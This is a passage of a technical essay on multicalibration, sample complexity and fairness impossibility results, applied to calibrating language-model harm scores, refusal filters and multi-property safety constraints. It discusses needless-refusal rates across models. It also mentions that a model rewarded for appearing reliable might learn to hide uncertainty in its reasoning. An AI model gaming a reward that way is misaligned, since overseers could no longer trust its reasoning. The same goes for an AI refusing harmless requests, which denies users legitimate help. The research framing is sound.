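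Adding a group can even make the final predictor worse, because it can change which correction the algorithm makes first. The paper gives an example with three equally common inputs whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6, while the predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two inputs, the algorithm corrects each of them separately and ends with 1, 0 and 0.2. If a group containing all three inputs is added, the largest available correction is to raise both predictions of 0.2 to 0.8, the average true probability for those two inputs. All three predictions are then 0.8, and the algorithm stops because the remaining errors fall within its very loose tolerance. The average squared distance from the truth is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

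The researchers also tried the method on safety, using 4,680 responses from the BeaverTails dataset that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The raw score had a squared error of 0.166. Using topic groups reduced the error to 0.107, and adding fifteen reasoning groups reduced it to 0.102. But the typical gap on the worst topic rose from 26 to 33 points, a harmful spillover, although the estimates for single topics are uncertain.

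A longer text needs more than one score, because it can mix true claims with false ones. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) split biographies written by language models into claims and scored each one. Ordinary calibration worked well overall but poorly on subgroups, such as biographies of men or of women. Using information about the groups consistently improved calibration, both within the groups and across the whole dataset.

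Liu and Wu also tested a method that deletes claims whose confidence is below a threshold. The method sets the threshold so that the remaining claims in a biography are all true with a chosen probability, say 90%. To make this hold for each group, it finds the group furthest from 90%, resets the threshold for that group's members, and repeats. Multicalibration uses the same loop but adjusts predictions instead of thresholds.

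### Changing the probabilities of words

A confidence score leaves the text itself unchanged. Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, went a step further and adjusted a model's choice of words. They generalised multicalibration by replacing the prediction error with any list of numbers s(x) that measures a problem, and by requiring

E[⟨s(x), g(x)⟩] ≤ α for every g in G.

The angle brackets mean that we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. Each g can now pick out certain entries of s(x) as well as certain inputs x.

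To reduce gender bias, let p(x) list the probability of every word in the vocabulary after the prompt x, and let s(x) be the difference between p(x) and the average of p over all prompts. Each g picks out a group A of prompts, such as those that mention a woman, and a list U of words, such as stereotypically male professions. With a second version of each g that has the opposite sign, the requirement becomes

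Pr[A] · |Pr[word in U | A] − Pr[word in U]| ≤ α.

This is the size-weighted parity condition of Kearns and colleagues, with choosing a word from the list in place of accepting an applicant. The algorithm enforces it as follows:

1. Find a group of prompts and a list of words that violate the condition.
2. If the words are too likely in that group, subtract a small amount from the probability of each one after every prompt in the group. If they are too unlikely, add it.
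3. The results may no longer be valid probabilities, so replace them with the closest set that is.
4. Repeat until no violation remains.

The process ends for the same reason as multicalibration, with the average squared distance between p(x) and the overall average in place of the squared error. This distance does not measure prediction error, and it would be zero for a model that ignored the prompt and always used the same word probabilities, so the proof does not guarantee the quality of the text. In practice, the quality depends on starting from the original model's probabilities and stopping as soon as the condition holds.

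Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word in a sentence. They used six word lists covering stereotyped professions and adjectives, as well as pleasant and unpleasant words, and set α, the limit on each gap, to 0.002. In the paper's main plot, every gap is below that limit.

The averages over ten runs are less impressive. Of the 12 average gaps (six lists, each tested with male and female prompts), six fell, four stayed the same and two rose. The largest fall was 0.0007. Three gaps remained above 0.002, including the one for pleasant words after male prompts, which rose from 0.0026 to 0.0031. The clearest success was the fall from 0.0017 to 0.0012 for stereotypically female adjectives after female prompts, because that result hardly varied between runs. The team calls the overall improvement significant, but the gaps were already tiny, and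 most of the changes were smaller than the variation between runs.

To check quality, the team computed cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well a model predicts words (lower is better). It was 9.9291 before the correction and 9.9285 after. Both figures are suspiciously high. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 30,500 entries in BERT's vocabulary would score about 10.33 (using natural logarithms), and BERT predicts missing words far better than that. The test may therefore have measured something other than the quality of BERT's predictions.

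### Filtering for several behaviours at once

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles several behavioural properties together by filtering finished responses. The provider chooses a score for each property and ranks the scores by priority. The system compares a response's scores with their thresholds in that order. The first score above its threshold determines the intervention, for example a refusal, a second attempt or an added warning. If no score is above its threshold, the user gets the original response. Each filter has a limit on the average cost of its interventions.

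Suppose a provider has 1,000 sample responses and uses refusal for every filter, at a cost of 1 each. It allows refusals of 5% for violence, 3% for privacy violations and 2% for uncertainty. The basic method sets the thresholds one after another:

1. Rank all 1,000 responses by violence score, and set the threshold so that the filter catches the top 50.
2. Rank the remaining 950 by privacy score, and set the threshold to catch the top 30.
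3. Rank the remaining 920 by uncertainty, and set the threshold to catch the top 20.

The other 900 responses go out unchanged. These thresholds fit the sample exactly, so they might exceed a budget on new responses. MultiRisk therefore counts one extra, unseen response as if the filter would catch it and use as much of the budget as a single catch can. With 50 catches, the estimate for the violence filter becomes 51/1,001, just over 5%, so the filter may catch only 49. If some interventions use more of the budget than others, the method also sets each later threshold as though the earlier filters had let slightly more through.

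Joshi and colleagues prove that each filter's expected cost on a new response is then within its budget. The guarantee holds for any distribution of responses, as long as the sample and the new response come from the same distribution. The costs must also have a known maximum, and the budgets must be achievable with the highest thresholds allowed.

These budgets limit how much the filters intervene, but they don't limit the harm that gets through. If 200 of the 1,000 responses were violent, the violence filter would still catch only 49, and at least 151 would go on to the other filters. MultiRisk therefore doesn't enforce limits of the kind E[sⱼ] ≤ bⱼ that alignment researchers usually write. A provider who wants to limit harm would have to set a budget for the harmful responses that pass every filter.

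Because the filters are in priority order, each threshold affects only its own filter and the later ones, so the method can set each threshold once. With 100 possible values for each of three thresholds, this takes a few hundred checks, while a search over all combinations would take a million. The provider can also add a fourth filter at the end without changing the first three. The order affects the outcome, because a response that would trigger two filters counts only against the budget of the first.

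Without an order, a provider could use Learn then Test, a general method that keeps the combinations of thresholds that pass a statistical test for every constraint. It works for constraints of any form. But testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. This makes it cautious, and it tends to leave part of each budget unused.

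Joshi and colleagues compared the methods on responses from Alpaca-7B, using 500 prompts to set the thresholds and another 500 to test them. One harm score covered violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and another covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model was about its own words. All three filters replaced the response with the same short refusal, which was penalized for its unhelpfulness as measured by a reward model.

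MultiRisk kept all three costs close to their targets across a wide range of budgets. It also achieved lower total unhelpfulness among the responses that passed, which was the quantity it aimed to minimise, than three versions of Learn then Test. With 500 examples, the basic method without the safety margin performed almost identically, but the team shows that the basic method's costs can be arbitrarily far over budget in the worst case. The reported results cover costs and helpfulness, but not how many harmful responses reached the user.

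### What the successes have in common

All these methods require a fixed model, so after retraining, a developer has to collect new responses and fit the corrections again. The reasoning-based predictor's scores are also deliberately not used as a training reward, because a model rewarded for appearing reliable might learn to hide the signs of uncertainty in its reasoning that the predictor relies on.

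Calibration also depends on the mix of prompts staying the same. The combined predictor, when calibrated on MMLU and tested on PopQA, had a squared error of 0.259. The raw score's error was 0.382, but giving every answer a score equal to the model's average accuracy on PopQA would have reduced the error to 0.166. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on MMLU gave an error of 0.269, which was worse than the raw score's 0.233. The two benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and the model answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't cover prompts designed to cause failures, which are among the most important for safety.

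The targets were also easy to measure. A trivia answer either matches the reference or doesn't, and a computer can add up the probabilities of the words on a list. It is much harder to reliably label whether a long piece of advice is honest, and a predictor calibrated to poor labels reproduces their mistakes.

Finally, the number of properties was small. The confidence scores covered dozens of groups but only one property at a time. MultiRisk handled three properties. Its theory allows any number, but the guarantee that a filter will use nearly all of its budget weakens quickly as filters are added. If costs range from 0.5 to 1, the theorem needs about 1,750 examples to ensure that the last of three filters comes within 0.01 of its budget. For the last of ten filters, the same formula gives about 3.9 million.

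## What does it cost to add one more group, and what to add one more property?

Adding one more group to a model's constraints takes very little extra data. Adding one more property can take almost as little if the developer only wants to estimate the property's average, but it can take ten times as much data as before if the developer requires every prediction to be right given the predictions for all the other properties.

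The usual measure of this cost is sample complexity, the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

### Many averages from one sample

Suppose a developer runs a model on n random prompts and a judge gives each response a harm score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the average score misses the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). If the developer uses the same responses to estimate k averages, the probability that at least one of them misses is at most k times as large. Setting that probability to δ and solving for n gives

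n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, estimating one average takes 185 examples, estimating 100 takes 415, and estimating a million takes 876. Doubling the number of averages adds about 35 examples.

The same formula applies to groups and properties, but the labelling work differs. One harm score counts towards every group that contains the prompt, so new groups need no new labels. For a new property, somebody has to score every response again. Estimating ten properties takes 3,000 scores (ten for each of 300 responses), compared with 185 for one property.

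The figures for groups also weight errors by group size, as the fairness conditions do. Of 876 random prompts, only about nine would belong to a group with a 1% share. To estimate that group's own average to within 0.1, the developer needs 185 examples from the group, or about 18,500 random prompts unless the developer can collect examples from the group directly.

### Why calibration within groups costs more

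Plain calibration, with no groups, takes only the data needed to estimate one average, about 1/ε² examples ignoring constants, because a predictor that gives everyone the overall average is calibrated. A few groups don't change this much. Three overlapping groups divide a population into at most eight kinds of people, based on which groups each person is in, and a predictor can give each kind its own average using about 8/ε² examples. But the data this method needs doubles with every new group, and twenty groups could require a million separate averages.

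*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) shows that if the number of groups grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, about ε⁻³ examples are enough to reach error ε, and some collections of groups require that many whatever the method. Both results hold up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1 this is 1,000 examples, compared with 100 for plain calibration. Converted to the same measure of error, the guarantee for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm requires about ε⁻⁷ examples, or 10 million.

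The number of tests that a predictor has to pass explains why ε⁻³ examples are enough. If the predictor rounds its predictions to steps of ε, it has about K = 1/ε possible values, and a group's multicalibration error is the sum of the absolute errors at those values. Because an absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, this sum is at most ε exactly when the signed sum of the K errors is at most ε for every choice of plus and minus signs. There are 2ᴷ such choices, so |G| groups produce |G| · 2ᴷ tests.

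Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that a learner can satisfy any finite list A of such tests with about log|A|/ε² examples, the same rate as for measuring a list of averages. The logarithm of |G| · 2ᴷ is log|G| plus a constant times K, which gives a total of about

(1/ε + log|G|) / ε² = ε⁻³ + ε⁻² · log|G|.

The groups appear only inside the logarithm. The ε⁻³ comes from the sign patterns, which multiply with every additional prediction value.

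The proof that some cases need this many examples uses a population designed to be hard. It has m kinds of input, with m close to 1/ε, and the true probability rises in steps from one kind to the next. A hidden bit for each kind shifts its probability by roughly 1/m. A small collection of groups is enough to force any well-multicalibrated predictor to stay close to these probabilities, so its predictions reveal the hidden bits. Telling apart two coins whose probabilities differ by 1/m takes about m² tosses, so learning all m bits takes about m² examples of each kind, or m³ in total. A population with less hidden detail may need far fewer examples.

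The April algorithm produces a randomised predictor, which can give two identical people different predictions. Fixing its random choices in advance can make it less well calibrated. Suppose half of all cases are of type A, with outcome 0, and half are of type B, with outcome 1. A predictor gives type A the value 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and gives type B the value 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Type B then makes up a third of the cases that receive 1/3 and two-thirds of the cases that receive 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if each type always gets the same one of those two values, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

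Noarov and Roth (2026) avoid this by first estimating a range for the average outcome of each input that recurs in the data. The more often an input recurs, the narrower its range and the less the predictor can randomise, so fixing the random choices does little damage. Their predictor is deterministic and still needs only about ε⁻³ examples, while the best earlier deterministic method needed about ε⁻⁶.

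### Groups that nobody can list

The logarithmic dependence on the number of groups assumes that the algorithm can go through the groups one by one. This is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees over a patient's records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can access the groups only through a search procedure, which returns the group that best fits a given set of weighted examples. For such classes, the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide in every possible way, replaces log|G| as the measure of size.

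A learner that can work through the class needs about ε⁻³ + d · ε⁻² examples, while Okoroafor's algorithm, which uses only the search procedure, needs about d · ε⁻³. With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, that is about 11,000 examples compared with 100,000. When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that makes a reasonable number of searches can do substantially better in the worst case. Rich classes of groups therefore need more data in practice than the logarithmic estimate, although the amount grows linearly with d, not exponentially.

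### Predicting several properties jointly

With k properties, a prediction is a list of k numbers. Joint calibration requires that among the cases that receive a given list, every number on it is right. Lu and colleagues prove that for any fixed k of at least 2, this takes about

ε^(−(k+2)) + ε⁻² · log|G|

examples when done within every group. Setting k = 1 recovers the bound for ordinary multicalibration. With ε = 0.1, natural logarithms and all constants ignored, the formula gives:

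| Properties predicted jointly | 100 groups | 1 million groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,461 | 2,382 |
| 2 | 10,461 | 11,382 |
| 3 | 100,461 | 101,382 |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000,461 | 1,000,000,001,382 |

Going from 100 groups to a million adds 921 examples in every row. Each additional property multiplies the main term by ten.

The reason is again the number of sign patterns. If each property has 1/ε possible values, there are (1/ε)ᵏ lists of values, or 10 billion for ten properties at ε = 0.1. Each list has its own signs, so the logarithm of the number of tests grows like (1/ε)ᵏ, and dividing by ε² gives the formula. The lower bound uses a grid of (1/ε)ᵏ kinds of input, each with one hidden bit that takes about 1/ε² examples to learn.

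The trillion in the last row is only a rough guide. The upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors, which are large when k is large. For ten properties at ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 45 million examples, roughly 22,000 times smaller than the trillion. Both bounds also omit constants that can depend on k.

The theorem concerns related features of a single outcome. A closer match for a language model is a predictor that reads a prompt and estimates the model's average scores on properties such as harm and refusal across its responses. Lu and colleagues report that earlier work found the same exponent, k + 2, for predicting the averages of k quantities at once. All these bounds cover only the number of examples needed to train a predictor of behaviour, not the number needed to train the language model itself to behave well.

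### What separate predictors leave out

Even with this bound, 300 responses are enough to estimate the averages of all ten properties. Training ten separate predictors, each multicalibrated for its own property, also takes relatively few examples, because a developer can fit them all on one shared set. Keeping the chance that any of them fails small adds only about log k/ε² examples. For ten properties and a million groups at ε = 0.1, the formula gives a total of roughly 2,600 examples.

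Separate predictors can mislead anyone who uses them together. Suppose one predictor estimates a harm score of 0.2 for every prompt, and another estimates a 10% chance of refusal for half the prompts and 50% for the rest. The actual harm averages 0.4 in the first half and zero in the second. The harm predictor is calibrated, because the average among prompts rated 0.2 is 0.2. But a developer looking for prompts with little harm and few refusals will choose the first half, where the average harm is twice the estimate.

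In this case a few extra groups solve the problem. Once the refusal predictor is held fixed, "prompts with a predicted refusal rate of 10%" is an ordinary group. The developer can add it to the harm predictor's list, and the data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Joint calibration needs much more data when the developer wants the errors over all combinations of predictions to add up to at most ε.

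### Cheaper guarantees

Multiaccuracy doesn't split groups by predicted value, so it involves no sign patterns and its complexity is only about log|G|/ε². *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026) works out the complexity when calibration over the whole population is also required. Multiaccuracy and calibration together are enough for several of multicalibration's uses, including some where one predictor must serve many loss functions.

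The savings are clearer at higher accuracy. The table uses ε = 0.01 and a million groups, and omits constants. L is the logarithm of the number of groups.

| Guarantee | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | L/ε² | 138,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | L/ε² + ε^(−5/2) | 238,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | L/ε² + L^(1/3) · ε^(−8/3) | 655,000 |
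| Multicalibration | L/ε² + ε⁻³ | 1,138,000 |

Randomness helps here by reducing rounding error. A predictor with a score of 0.63 can output 0.6 with probability 70% and 0.7 with probability 30%, which keeps the average at 0.63. On a well-chosen grid of m values, the calibration errors from neighbouring values nearly cancel, and rounding adds an error of about 1/m² instead of 1/m. The predictor then needs about 10 values instead of 100 at ε = 0.01, so there are far fewer sign patterns to control. A deterministic predictor can't round this way, and the method that achieves the deterministic rate in the table can take exponential time.

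Another way to save data is to decide in advance when the predictions have to be right. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, predict d numbers at once and require them to be right on average over each event in a chosen list. An event can depend on the input and on the prediction itself. After T rounds of prediction, the average error on an event that occurred in T_E of them is at most about

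ln(d · |E| · T) / √T_E,

where |E| is the number of events on the list. This holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The number of properties d is now inside the logarithm, where it costs very little.

For example, suppose a moderation system predicts ten scores for each response and uses them to choose whether to send it, add a warning or block it. Each of these three choices is an event. If the system has added a warning to 10% of the first million responses, the error of each predicted score on those responses is at most about 0.054, ignoring constants. With twenty scores, the bound would be 0.057.

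If the loss from each choice is a weighted sum of the true scores, this guarantee is enough for the system to act on its predictions as if they were true. Noarov and colleagues show that a decision maker who does this will have little regret. In the moderation example, the system could not have done much better by, say, blocking every response to which it had added a warning. The formula also allows a list of all 10 billion combinations of ten scores, but a million responses would leave almost all of those combinations empty, so the bound would guarantee nothing about them.

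Some losses are not weighted sums. For example, a company might regard one very severe response as worse than ten mild ones with the same total score. The standard approach turns each outcome into m features so that the loss becomes a weighted sum of them, but m can be huge or infinite. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the decision maker always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss, even checking that the predictions are right given each action requires at least about √m examples.

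They remove the dependence on m by making decisions gradual, so that actions with a higher predicted loss become less likely but never impossible. The number of examples then depends on the number of actions and the accuracy, growing as 1/ε⁴. Their algorithm can correct an existing predictor without increasing its squared error.

### Why variance and tail risk need a partner

For some properties, calibration is impossible with any amount of data. In an example from Lu and colleagues, two contexts are equally common, and the outcome is always 1 in the first and always 2 in the second. These could be two kinds of patient, who stay in hospital for exactly one day and exactly two days, and the task could be to predict the variance of the stay. The variance is zero within each kind, so if both kinds are on the list of groups, the predictor has to output zero for everybody. But if "all patients"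 is also on the list, calibration compares that zero with the variance of all the stays together, which is 1/4 because each stay is half a day from the average of 1.5. So no variance predictor, even one that outputs the correct variance for each kind of patient, can be calibrated on all three groups.

Predicting the mean as well as the variance removes the conflict. One kind of patient now receives a predicted mean of 1 and variance of 0, and the other a mean of 2 and variance of 0. Calibration pools only cases with the same predicted mean and variance, so it never mixes the two kinds, and a variance of 0 is right for both.

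Noarov and Roth's 2023 paper identifies which properties have this problem. Under mild technical conditions, the true values of a continuous property are calibrated on every population if and only if the property is elicitable, meaning that it is the best answer under some loss function. Elicitability matters here because if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, so does any mixture of them. For example, pooling two groups that both average 0.3 gives an average of 0.3. If a property doesn't behave this way, some pair of distributions has the same value but a mixture with a different one. Assigning those two distributions to two kinds of input produces a counterexample like the one with the patients.

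The theorem matters to developers who worry more about a model's worst responses than its average ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of this tail risk. At the 90% level, it is the average score of the worst 10% of responses. Noarov and Roth show that CVaR can't be multicalibrated by itself.

In an invented example, every response on one topic has a harm score of 0.5. On a second, equally common topic, 5% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0. The worst tenth of responses averages 0.5 within each topic. When the topics are pooled, the worst tenth consists of the 2.5% of responses that score 1 and another 7.5% that score 0.5, which together average 0.625. Reporting 0.5 would therefore be correct for each topic but wrong for the two combined.

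Predicting the cut-off for the worst tenth along with its average solves this. The cut-off is 0.5 on the first topic and zero on the second, so the predictions for the two topics differ and calibration no longer pools them. By Lu and colleagues' bound, predicting this pair takes about ε⁻⁴ examples, which at ε = 0.1 is ten times as many as a single average takes. Most other distortion risk measures, a large family used in finance, also fail when predicted alone. The main exceptions are means and quantiles.

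A developer can avoid the extra work by choosing the cut-off in advance. The share of responses with a harm score above 0.8 is an average of yes-or-no outcomes, so it is elicitable and no harder to enforce than any other average. It doesn't show how far above 0.8 the scores go, but the average excess over 0.8 does, and that is also an ordinary average.

### Reaching agreement on many objectives

Adding objectives can also increase how much people and AI systems need to communicate before they agree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models N agents, some human and some AI, who discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every one of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and different private information about which state is true. They take turns announcing the value they currently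 expect, and everyone updates on what they hear. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε on every objective.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case any procedure needs at least about M · N² · log(1/ε) bits of communication. Perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement after at most about

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)

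messages. The M³ comes from dividing up the allowed probability of failure. For all M objectives to succeed together, each may fail with probability of only δ/M, which makes each discussion M² times as long, and there are M discussions.

Doubling the number of objectives, M, doubles the lower bound but can increase the upper bound almost eightfold. With two agents, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, going from five objectives to ten raises the upper bound from about 160 million messages to 1.28 billion, and the lower bound from about 66 bits to 133. The bounds are far apart, and they use different units because one message in the main theorem can be a number with unlimited digits. The same upper bound holds if agents may announce only "low", "medium" or "high". Doubling M could therefore increase the communication needed in the worst case by anywhere from a modest to a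 very large amount.

Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and Nayebi's upper bound on the time they need grows exponentially with the number of states. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable for procedures that estimate beliefs this way, because a rare but important state may not appear until the agents have drawn a huge number of samples.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a short list of objectives. The lower bound supports this conclusion if the list is exponentially long, but for a list of ordinary length M, the bound grows only in proportion to M. This is still faster than the number of responses needed to measure averages, which grows logarithmically because the same responses can be used for every average. In Nayebi's worst case, what the agents learn about one objective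 doesn't help with the next.

The message counts measure how much the agents communicate to bring their expectations together, not how much training a model needs. The agents don't adjust a language model's weights or collect labelled examples, so they could all agree that a model's expected harm is 0.4 without making it any less harmful. The procedure also handles the objectives one at a time, and agreement on one never undoes agreement on another, so nothing in it corresponds to spillover.

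## When can the constraints not all be satisfied?

Some constraints contradict one another, so no model can satisfy them all. Fairness theorists have proved this for calibration and equal error rates, which conflict whenever two groups differ in how often an outcome occurs and nobody can predict it perfectly. No such proof exists for reducing both harmful answers and needless refusals, and some recent language models have done so. Conflicts among a model's users are harder to remove because they would remain even if the model made no mistakes.

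### Finding a model that meets every limit

Constraints are jointly feasible if at least one model satisfies all of them. The simplest way to prove this is to name such a model. A model that predicts the true probabilities satisfies multicalibration, and a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies parity.

A language model that treats every prompt the same way can't keep both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests low. If it refuses everything, it gives no harmful answers but refuses all harmless requests. If it refuses at random with probability q, it answers a share 1 − q of the harmful requests and refuses a share q of the harmless ones. These two rates always add up to 100%, so the model can't meet a pair of limits that add up to less than that, as any useful pair would.

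A model that refused exactly the harmful requests would meet both limits, but it may not be able to distinguish those requests from the prompt alone. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a software flaw, and 100 of them are attackers. A model given only the text must treat them all alike, so it can't hold both rates to 10% if its only options are a full answer and a refusal. It needs either more information about the sender or a reply that helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic uses information about the sender when it gives only vetted users direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards.

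Proving that limits conflict is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible model. One method is to find weights λⱼ ≥ 0 for which every policy has

Σⱼ λⱼ · (E[sⱼ] − bⱼ) > 0.

A policy that met all its limits would make this sum zero or negative, so no such policy exists. In the invented example of sequential fine-tuning, harmful answers and needless refusals added up to 8% at every level of caution, while the limits added up to 6%. With both weights equal to 1, the sum is always 2%, so no level of caution meets both limits. This result rules out only the models in the example.

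If the developer allows mixtures of policies, weights of this kind exist whenever the limits conflict, except in borderline cases. They play the same role as the Lagrange multipliers in the game between learner and auditor. When the limits conflict in that game, the penalty keeps rising but the violation continues. With a neural network, however, this can instead happen because training failed to find a good model.

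Checking constraints two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose a reply may have at most 100 words and must contain a warning, a list of sources and a worked answer, each of which takes 40 words. Any two fit within the limit, but all three together take 120 words.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that flag criminal defendants as likely to reoffend. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. PPV is the tool's precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR is its false positive rate, and FNR is its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it fails to flag.

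The tool correctly flags a share p · (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The only exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never flags anyone correctly. For example, with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups:

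| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

This explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both races. Chouldechova found both claims consistent with the data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both races, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black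 defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants, which widens the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People whose outcome is 1 have the same average score in both groups.
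- People whose outcome is 0 have the same average score in both groups.

Let y be the average score of people whose outcome is 1, and x the average score of those whose outcome is 0. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

(1 − p) · x + p · y = p.

If y is less than 1, this rearranges to

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

The second and third conditions make x and y the same for both groups, so the left side is also the same, and the groups must have equal base rates unless y equals 1. In that case, x is 0 and the scores predict every outcome perfectly. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximate versions of the conditions require something close to one of these two cases. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including by a human judge.

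When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a score can't both be calibrated within each group and have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome. The true probabilities satisfy the first constraint and a constant score satisfies the second, so each is feasible alone. Showing that a model can meet each constraint separately therefore doesn't establish that it can meet them all at once.

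### When each group wants its own best predictor

An alternative to equal treatment is for a single model to serve each group about as well as the best predictor available for that group (Blum and Lykouris, 2019, *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*). This is easy when the groups don't overlap, because the system can use a different predictor for each, but it can be impossible when they do.

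In their example, groups A and B each have 100 members, and 20 people belong to both. The 80 people only in A all have outcome 1, and the 80 only in B all have outcome 0. Of the 20 in both groups, 10 have outcome 1 and 10 have outcome 0, and nothing distinguishes the first 10 from the second. Each group wants to minimise the average of its false positive and false negative rates.

Group A prefers a prediction of 0 for the shared people. It then has no false positives and misses 10 of its 90 positive members, so its score is (0 + 1/9)/2 = 1/18, or about 6%. Group B prefers a prediction of 1 for them and also gets 1/18. But one model has to choose a single probability q of predicting 1 for the shared people, which gives

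score for A = (1 + 8q)/18
score for B = (9 − 8q)/18.

The two scores always add up to 10/18. At best, both groups get 5/18, or about 28%, which is five times what either could have alone.

The conflict disappears if each group cares about its overall error rate. Any prediction for the shared people is wrong for 10 of them, so both groups have an error rate of 10%. More generally, Blum and Lykouris show that one algorithm can nearly match every group's best predictor on overall error, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. In overall error, a mistake about a person counts equally in every group that person belongs to, whereas with separate error rates for each outcome, it counts for more in groups where few people have that person's outcome. Here, wrongly predicting 1 for someone with outcome 0 raises A's error rate for that outcome nine times as much as B's.

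The same conflict can arise when developers score a language model on each group of prompts by averaging its harmful-answer rate and its needless-refusal rate. This can happen if two groups share some ambiguous prompts, and harmful requests are rare in one group but common in the other. Developers can avoid the conflict by scoring each response once and averaging over all the prompts in a group, although common kinds of prompts then affect the score more than rare ones.

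### Refusal filters for different groups of users

Chouldechova's formula applies unchanged to a filter that decides which requests to refuse. A positive case is a harmful request, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter refuses. With the numbers in the table above, the filter would refuse 20% of harmless requests from the first group and 5% from the second, even though it is equally precise for both.

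If harmful requests are more common in one group than another, equalising a filter's error rates makes the share of refused requests that are harmful differ between the groups. Suppose 1% of requests in one group are harmful and 0.1% in another, and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and misses 20% of harmful ones in both. About 45% of the refused requests are harmful in the first group, but only 7% in the second. A company that investigates users after a refusal would therefore investigate mostly innocent people in the second group.

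A more accurate filter narrows the gap between the groups. If precision in the example with base rates of 50% and 20% rose to 0.98 and the false negative rate fell to 0.02, the share of harmless requests refused would fall from 20% to 2% in the first group and from 5% to 0.5% in the second. The first group's rate would still be four times the second's, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5.

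According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more, and cover a broader range of dual-use risks, for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The formula implies that if flagged users send harmful requests more often, OpenAI can't give them the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate as everyone else. It doesn't determine how much the refusal standards should differ.

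### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Neither impossibility theorem implies that helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Within one group, harmful answers are false negatives and needless refusals are false positives, and both rates can be zero. Making a given model more cautious usually reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals. However, a model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can have lower rates of both.

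Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open models, mostly from older generations, and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). Some of their results, from a benchmark of borderline requests, are:

| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
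| Airavata 7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

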